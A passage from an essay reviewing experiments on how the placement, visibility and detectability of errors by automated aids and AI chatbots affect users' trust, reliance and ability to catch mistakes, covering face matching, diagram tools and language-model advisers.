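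Errors on easy items may do this damage partly because people notice them. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to the errors of automated agents, points out that errors stand out when a task is easy. That explains why trust falls, but not why the distrust spreads to difficult items. It probably spreads because people think of competence as a single quality. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

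Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe a related habit, "human projection", of assuming that whatever is hard for people is also hard for an AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people had solved it. Other participants predicted that ChatGPT would solve about 90% of the easiest problems but only 65% of the hardest.

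The researchers then showed each participant one success or failure by ChatGPT and asked again about its chances of solving a different, hard problem. A failure lowered expectations modestly more if the problem was easy. In their regression, the drop was about five percentage points larger when 9% of people had got the problem wrong than when 77% had. Difficulty mattered more for successes. Solving a very hard problem raised expectations about 13 points more than solving a very easy one.

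This inference is reasonable when the items that are hard for people are also hard for the aid, because an error on an easy item is then good evidence that the aid will do badly on hard ones. In face matching, people tend to be more accurate on the matching pairs to which software gives high scores, so an officer has some reason to make this inference. Users of the version of ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux tested had no such reason.

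#### Unreasonable answers from a chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested reactions to real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. The answers were about equally useless, but only some came from misunderstandings that a person might have had. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

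Trust fell 75% more after the unreasonable errors. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a set of parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable errors, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Fewer of them also used it afterwards (1.3% against 3.3%), but those percentages represent roughly 6 and 15 people. The parents who rated Dewey's answers found most of them very useful, so these participants were turning down a good source because its rare mistakes were unreasonable.

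### Diagrams from a generative AI tool

More recent evidence on whether easy errors reduce use is weaker. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, either in a straight line or with a complication such as a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants saw the diagrams in roughly ascending or descending order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to spot.

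To measure reliance, the researchers asked participants to bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them $0.50. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Their best strategy was therefore to bid what the chance was worth to them.

The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Anthis and colleagues expected bids to fall further when the errors were on easy diagrams, partly because Papenmeier and colleagues had found that people judge a model less accurate when it errs on items described as easy. Participants bid $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a small difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

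The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about five cents, so it is good evidence against an effect of that size. It doesn't rule out a difference of two or three cents, which is how much two extra errors lowered bids. There were also signs that participants noticed the easy errors. Their general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell significantly more after easy errors than after hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while people who did so more often showed no such difference.

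Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with an odd pattern of errors as long as they can see it clearly. Someone who knows that a tool fails on three-box diagrams can plan around that, much as people rely on calculators that can't hold a conversation. Dewey's errors followed no visible pattern, which might be why they put more people off. Alternatively, opposite reactions may have cancelled out in the average bid. A participant who had learned that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones.

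Participants in this experiment also decided whether to use the tool before seeing its output, and the researchers had already pointed out its errors. The results therefore reflect the damage that errors on easy items do to the aid's reputation, but not the advantage that users can catch such errors.

### Equally accurate aids with different errors

Both effects could operate in an experiment that Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi presented in 2022 in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*. They first had 305 people make 50 predictions without help. Depending on the task, participants judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. The researchers used the share of right answers to measure how hard each case was for people.

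The researchers then built aids by reversing some of the correct answers. An aid with human-like errors was wrong on the cases that people most often got wrong, and one with "anti human-like" errors was wrong on the cases that people most often got right. A third kind made errors at random. Within each task, all three kinds had the same accuracy, which was either that of a majority vote among people (60% to 76%) or 84%.

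In the main experiment, 596 new participants judged the same 50 cases, giving an answer before and after the aid's advice. They received feedback on the first 25. On the other 25 they received none, but gained or lost 10 cents for each right or wrong answer. The last two rows of this table come from the researchers' statistical model:

| | Human-like errors (hard cases) | Random errors | Anti human-like errors (easy cases) |
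|---|---|---|---|
| Aid contradicted the first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| User switched after a contradiction | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Switched when the aid was right | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Switched when the aid was wrong | 34% | 21% | 12% |

Participants also rated the aids with human-like errors as more useful, more predictable and about six percentage points more accurate than those that made errors on easy cases, although both kinds were actually equally accurate.

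The aids that erred on easy cases nevertheless changed more answers in total, because their labels contradicted people's answers more than twice as often. They also improved accuracy slightly more, though the difference was barely significant. If each condition had the same number of participants, the published rates imply that accuracy rose from about 63% to 70% with human-like errors and to 73% with errors on easy cases. Someone who copied every label would have averaged about 75% with either kind of aid.

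Participants gained more when the aid's errors were on easy cases, but they also fell further short of the best possible score. A user who took all the good advice and none of the bad would have scored about 98% with errors on easy cases and 82% with human-like errors. Participants reached roughly 75% of the first figure and 85% of the second.

In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' model, the gap between switching to right advice and switching to wrong advice was nearly twice as wide when the aid erred on easy cases as when its errors were human-like. This suggests that the kind of error helps people tell good advice from bad, although the researchers see no evidence that it does. The wider gap needn't mean that participants became better judges of advice. When an aid errs on an easy case, it contradicts a right answer that the user is probably sure of, and people seldom give up such answers.

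The same point makes it harder to tell why people switched more often when the aid made human-like errors. They may have thought better of the aid, as their ratings suggest, but the two aids also contradicted people on different cases. An aid that errs only on hard cases mostly contradicts people who have made a mistake on an easy one, and they may see the mistake as soon as the aid points it out. A cleaner test would compare how often people switched on cases of medium difficulty, where both aids gave the same label.

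### How overlap limits what users can correct

An aid's errors overlap with a user's when both tend to be wrong on the same items. For example, two aids might each mislabel 10 of 100 items that have two possible answers. In both cases, the user working alone is 80% accurate over all 100 items. The user is 90% accurate on the items the first aid mislabels and 40% accurate on the items the second aid mislabels.

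| | Errors on easy items | Errors on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers on the 10 mislabelled items | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong first answers on the other 90 | 19 | 14 |
| Highest possible score | 99 | 94 |
| Score of a user who adopts every label | 90 | 90 |
| Errors caught at the switching rates above | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Score at those rates | 85.7 | 85.2 |

To get the highest possible score, the user must keep every right first answer that the aid contradicts and give up every wrong one. When the aid's errors are on hard items, doing this can correct only four of its ten wrong labels. On the other six, the user has made the same mistake as the aid and sees no disagreement that would prompt a second look.

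Users fall short of these limits because they don't know in which disagreements the aid is wrong. With easy errors, they disagree with the aid 28 times and are right in 9 of those cases. With hard errors, they disagree 18 times and are right in 4. Anyone who always backs their own judgement therefore loses more correct answers than they gain. Users have to choose when to overrule the aid, and often they can only go by how sure they feel. That feeling is a fairly good guide on easy items. But where people are right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, something about the item is misleading them, and those who get it right have little reason to feel sure.

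The bottom rows apply the switching rates from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment. The user catches about three times as many errors when they fall on easy items, but the final scores differ by only half a point. With the aid that errs on easy items, the user keeps more right answers but also turns down more good advice. Low overlap can improve the score only if the user is more likely to switch when the aid is right than when it is wrong. If the user switches in the same share of disagreements either way, overlap doesn't affect the score. Switching half the time, for example, gives 85 with either aid.

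### An aid that errs only on the hardest items

If the three-error aid's mistakes all fall on items that the user answers correctly 40% of the time without help, the user will start with the right answer on only about one of them. At the switching rates above, the user catches 0.8 errors on average in the whole session and has little reason to doubt the aid.

Asking such a user to check more carefully would help little, because people usually get these items wrong even when they look carefully. Explanations may not help much either. Zhang et al. (2024) found that showing people which features had influenced an AI's advice reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on difficult ones. An officer would need better evidence, such as a second document or a sharper photograph.

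In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) studied aids of different accuracy on face pairs of different difficulty. The aids ranged from a highly accurate system to a simulated malfunction that gave the opposite of the AI's answer. According to *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, a summary by Castillo's research institute, ICREA, the malfunctioning aid could harm performance more than the accurate one helped, particularly when the task was hard. The malfunctioning aid was wrong far more often than a gate would be, so its users had many more chances to become suspicious.

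Few real decision aids make errors only on items that people also get wrong. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* reports that image classifiers make consistently different mistakes from people, even when the classifiers are more accurate overall. But developers are most likely to hear about and fix the errors that people find easy to spot.

Fixing easy errors lowers the catch rate even if users behave as before. At the rates used above, people would catch about 63% of the errors of an aid that makes seven easy errors and three hard ones. If the developer removes the seven easy errors, people would catch only 27% of the remaining errors. A researcher comparing the two versions might blame complacency for the lower catch rate, even though only the mix of errors changed. The unaided baseline guards against this mistake, which is a particular risk in experiments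 that reverse decisions near a system's threshold.

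## Whether users can tell that the aid was wrong

An error that the user doesn't detect looks like a correct label, so it can lower the user's accuracy but not their trust. Suppose one aid mislabels 2 of 60 items and another mislabels 20, but each aid's user notices only two errors. The two users may well trust their aids equally. The number, timing and placement of errors can change trust only through errors that users detect or think they have detected.

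Users can detect an error if feedback reveals it, if they are already sure of the right answer, or if the advice contains a visible flaw, such as a contradiction or an absurd claim. A label like "same person" includes no reasoning to check for flaws, so without feedback users must rely on their own knowledge.

### What disagreement reveals

Users without feedback can judge an aid partly by how often it disagrees with them, as they seem to have done in Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments. With two possible answers and independent errors, an aid of accuracy r and a user of accuracy u give the same answer on this share of items:

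agreement = r × u + (1 − r) × (1 − u)

The table compares a 95% accurate aid with a 75% accurate one. The last column gives the number of trials at which the difference in agreement reaches twice its standard error. This is a rough measure of how many trials a user would need to tell which aid they have.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with 95% aid | Agreement with 75% aid | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
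| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 65% | 64% | 58% | 266 |
| 80% | 77% | 65% | 57 |
| 95% | 91% | 73% | 19 |

People who guess between two answers agree with any aid half the time, however accurate it is. They can't use disagreement to judge the aid's accuracy, so the people who most need an aid are the least able to judge it.

Even if users often disagree with an aid, their disagreement may be a poor sign that it is wrong in a particular case. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the average participant's first answers differed from the system's on about 27 of the 78 pairs, and the system was wrong on fewer than three of those.

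### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on the effect of feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. Participants knew it might not always be correct.

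The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, because it argued for the right answer in all of them, half of them or none. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participant's first answer. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer:

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
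| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, written hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, written hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The experiments differed in how hard the participants were to persuade. In the first two, with 123 and 128 students, the last question was one they were unsure about, and the adviser was right about it roughly half the time. In the third, with 420 students, the last question was one they had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, so the adviser was always wrong. The third experiment also assigned feedback at random, which rules out the possibility that the first two had simply recruited different kinds of people.

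Participants followed an adviser with a good record far more than one with a bad record when they received feedback. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference, and the 10-point gap in favour of the bad adviser in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.

Feedback didn't always protect people from wrong advice. In Experiment 3, the adviser's last answer was always false. Feedback reduced adoption of that answer from 48% to 21% when the adviser was bad, but raised it from 38% to 67% when the adviser was good. Participants who had learned that the adviser was right four times out of four were more likely to give up a correct answer for its false one, though deferring to an adviser with such a record is often reasonable.

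Feedback also did not make people ignore a bad adviser when they were unsure. In Experiment 1, 61% adopted its answer after it had been wrong four times in a row. This may be more reasonable than it seems, because if someone's earlier experience of AI amounted to nine right answers out of ten, four errors would bring the total to nine out of fourteen, or 64%, which is still better than guessing.

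Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In Experiment 4, when the model contradicted participants, they adopted its answer 83% of the time in the first conversation and 90% of the time in the last if its record was good. The rise was not significant, but about 80% of the first answers in this comparison were true, compared with half of the last ones. In an exploratory comparison where half the answers were true at both points, adoption rose from 74% to 90%. Together with the rise from 38% to 67% in Experiment 3, this suggests that good feedback can also build trust.

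#### Why the record made no difference without feedback

The participant had answered all four opening questions confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. The good adviser agreed with the two correct answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones, while the bad adviser did the reverse. The two advisers looked the same to the participant, since each agreed twice and disagreed twice.

Participants' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they were right. They answered only about half of the 30 questions correctly, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who assumed the adviser was wrong whenever it contradicted them would have been mistaken nearly half the time. The result is therefore strong evidence about questions on which intuition misleads people, but weaker evidence about experts who have good reason to be confident.

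Earlier research found that people could learn without feedback under easier conditions. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which advisers estimated the dates of historical events. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, but wrong answers to a two-choice question don't differ in how far off they are. In an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, participants trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them, which helps when participants are usually right. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by making half the confident answers wrong.

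Participants picked up some signs of error. In the opening conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, they adopted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own, but only 48% of the false ones. They resisted about half of the bad adviser's false claims, but in the last conversation they followed it as often as other participants followed the good adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

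Participants' ratings are consistent with this. In Experiment 2, where they got no feedback, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong at 3.0 out of 7 if it had always been right in the opening conversations, and 4.0 if it had always been wrong. In Experiment 1, where they did get feedback, the ratings were 3.0 and 5.6. People without feedback apparently had a vague sense of the difference, but it didn't affect what they did next.

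#### Written hints and human advisers

The hint in Experiment 3 was a single message stating the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons. Across all conditions, participants adopted the model's final answer in 42% of conversations but in only 17% of cases with a hint. Feedback about the record affected how often they adopted the answer in both cases, and the two effects did not differ significantly. People may therefore treat a language model's record much as they treat the record of any other source, without developing a special trust through conversation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because changes in participants' confidence depended on the record slightly more in conversations than with hints (p = 0.049).

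In Experiment 4, some participants had another participant as their adviser. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record made participants significantly more likely to adopt the model's last answer, but not the human's.

The human advisers may have gained little from being right because they explained their answers badly. Jones and colleagues told them which answer to defend, whether or not they understood it. Even when that answer was true, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% of the model's. One adviser claimed that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". A listener who spots such a mistake in the argument may wrongly reject the correct answer.

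### When true claims are more persuasive

If people can spot bad arguments, true claims should persuade them more often than false ones. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling first and last conversations, in which the truth of the language model's advice didn't depend on its record. When the model contradicted participants, they adopted 81% of its true answers and 71% of its false ones.

The advantage of truth depended on how confident participants were at the start. According to the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point for participants who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Most of this increase came from participants who started out right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the chance that they would change their minds fell from 82% to 60%. For participants who started out wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

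Confidence alone didn't help people tell true answers from false ones, because true hints persuaded them no more often than false hints. Participants seem to have needed an argument that they could compare with what they already knew. The advantage of true answers was clearer with human advisers, who succeeded in 65% of their last conversations when defending a true answer and 33% when defending a false one. The figures for the language model were 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

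Some false answers were hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as large as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but the model sometimes had to argue for day 5, and it gave up in 54% of those conversations. Few conversations in the pooled comparison ended this way, and leaving those out strengthened the link between confidence and the advantage of truth.

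Such visible failures may become rarer. In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 abandoned its position in some conversations, but GPT-5 never did so in the 702 conversations of Experiment 4. The change of model probably explains only part of this difference, because the researchers had also dropped the questions that most often made GPT-4.5 give up.

These models argued for answers that the researchers had chosen. A model that makes a mistake on its own might defend it less skilfully, or abandon it as soon as the user objects. The participants also had no financial reason to get the answers right, and people might be more careful when a mistake has consequences for them.

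### Noticing that an aid has become less accurate

Detecting a decline in accuracy is harder than detecting a single error, because even a reliable aid sometimes makes several errors close together. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on this problem. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially 75% or 90% accurate. After at least 60 training trials, its accuracy stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. During the next 100 trials, participants checked the aid's answers and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become less accurate. Each person did this in 12 scenarios.

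The published model gives these chances that a typical participant would have reported a decline:

| Drop in accuracy | From 75%, by trial 40 | From 75%, by trial 100 | From 90%, by trial 40 | From 90%, by trial 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 31% | 2% | 9% |
| 5 points | 21% | 68% | 13% | 55% |
| 10 points | 49% | 91% | 53% | 94% |

A typical participant had a 50% chance of reporting a 10-point drop in accuracy by about trial 40 with either aid. For a 5-point drop, reaching that chance took about 70 trials with the less accurate aid and 90 with the more accurate one. In each case, the aid had by then made about four more errors than it would have without the drop.

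Participants whose aid started out 90% accurate were slower to report small declines than those whose aid started out 75% accurate, but they were better at telling a small decline from no decline. Participants with the less accurate aid also reported many declines that hadn't happened. If we treat a report after a 5-point drop as a hit and a report after no drop as a false alarm, d′ by trial 100 is about 1.5 for the 90% accurate aid and 1.0 for the 75% accurate one.

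Chance variation in the number of errors may explain part of this. A 5-point drop in accuracy adds five errors per 100 trials whatever the starting accuracy. If errors occur at random, the number in 100 trials has a standard deviation of 3.0 for a 90% accurate aid and 4.3 for a 75% accurate one, so the extra errors are easier to distinguish from chance when the aid is more accurate.

The aid made both false alarms and misses in the experiment, but Tan and colleagues combined them in the reanalysis, so the curves don't show whether people notice a decline sooner when it consists of one type of error rather than the other. People might notice extra false alarms sooner if a reported scratch is easier to check than an unreported one.

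Users would probably take longer to notice a decline at work. These participants knew that the aid might get worse, and watching for this was part of their task. Real declines can also be much smaller. If a passport gate's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, it would make four extra errors in about 4,000 decisions, and its operator would still have to recognise them as errors.

#### Estimating an aid's accuracy

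Longer experience doesn't necessarily correct a user's impression of an aid. Suppose a user notices half of its errors and never mistakes a correct label for a wrong one. A 90% accurate aid will then seem 95% accurate, and an 80% accurate aid will seem 90% accurate. The user will be more confident in these estimates after 1,000 trials than after 50, but the estimates will still be 5 and 10 percentage points too high.

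The user in this example is sensitive to accuracy, because they give the better aid the higher estimate, but poorly calibrated, because both estimates are too high. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines how sensitivity and calibration vary with users' exposure to an aid and with how noticeable its errors are. In this example, more exposure reduces the random variation in users' estimates, while more noticeable errors reduce the bias.

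### Trust after an improvement that users can't judge

Users may also fail to notice that an aid has improved. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves studied this in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (2024), with 300 people who checked an AI's names for either shapes or animals. Some items were familiar, such as circles or cats. Others were obscure animals, such as the markhor, or shapes the researchers had invented. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Participants received no feedback, so they could judge the AI only on the familiar items.

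Users relied on the items they knew to decide whether to believe the AI on the ones they didn't. The odds that they would accept its name for an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly. A user who would otherwise accept half of its names would then accept about 61%. Judging the AI this way works well if it is about equally accurate on both kinds of item. If it can identify cats but not markhors, users will trust it on markhors when they shouldn't.

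When the AI became less accurate, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.9 to 3.2 in the shape task and from 4.4 to 3.7 in the animal task. When accuracy returned to 80%, trust recovered only partly in the group that received no explanation. These participants could see that the AI had improved on the familiar items, but could not check whether it had also improved on the unfamiliar ones.

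Uncertainty may not be the only reason trust recovered only partly. Participants saw ten trials in which the AI was usually wrong, followed by only ten better ones. Pareek and colleagues had no comparison group that could judge every item, so they couldn't tell how much of the remaining distrust came from uncertainty and how much from the memory of recent errors.

Other groups read a message before the last ten items. Trust recovered most when the AI announced a model update, and it ended up higher than before the errors. An apology also helped, a promise to do better made little difference, and a denial of responsibility was the least effective. The AI's accuracy was the same in every group, so the differences came from the messages. Evidently, announcing an improvement can restore trust more than the improvement does. The experiment doesn't show how long this trust would have lasted if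 the AI had announced an update but kept making errors.

### Experiments with feedback and work without it

Some of the clearest evidence on how trust changes, including that of Yang and colleagues and of Freel and colleagues, comes from experiments in which participants learned the right answer after every trial. These findings describe how people react to errors they know about, and may not hold in work where people learn the right answer months later or never.

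Feedback at work can also be misleading. Jones and colleagues point out that the result of a job application depends on much more than the advice behind it. Some errors are also reported more often than others. A traveller whom a gate wrongly rejects will usually complain, but an impostor whom it admits won't. An operator may therefore hear about most of the wrongful rejections and almost none of the wrongful admissions, and conclude that the gate is too strict when its more serious fault is admitting impostors.

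Experimenters could study this by varying feedback along with the pattern of errors. In the earlier comparison of two aids with six errors each, they could tell some participants the right answer after every trial, some at the end of each block and some never. If clustered and scattered errors affected trust differently only in the first group, the difference would probably depend on immediate feedback.

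Asking participants which labels they thought were wrong would also show how many errors they had detected and how many correct labels they had wrongly suspected. Asking after every trial could make people check more carefully than usual, so a researcher could ask only half of each group, or wait until the end and show everyone a sample of the items again.

Occasional feedback would be closer to many real jobs, where someone later reviews a small share of decisions. If reviewers check a random tenth of the 60 trials, a user of the three-error aid has a 73% chance of learning of none of its errors. A user of the ten-error aid would learn of one error on average, which is too few to show that the errors all fall on the same kind of item.
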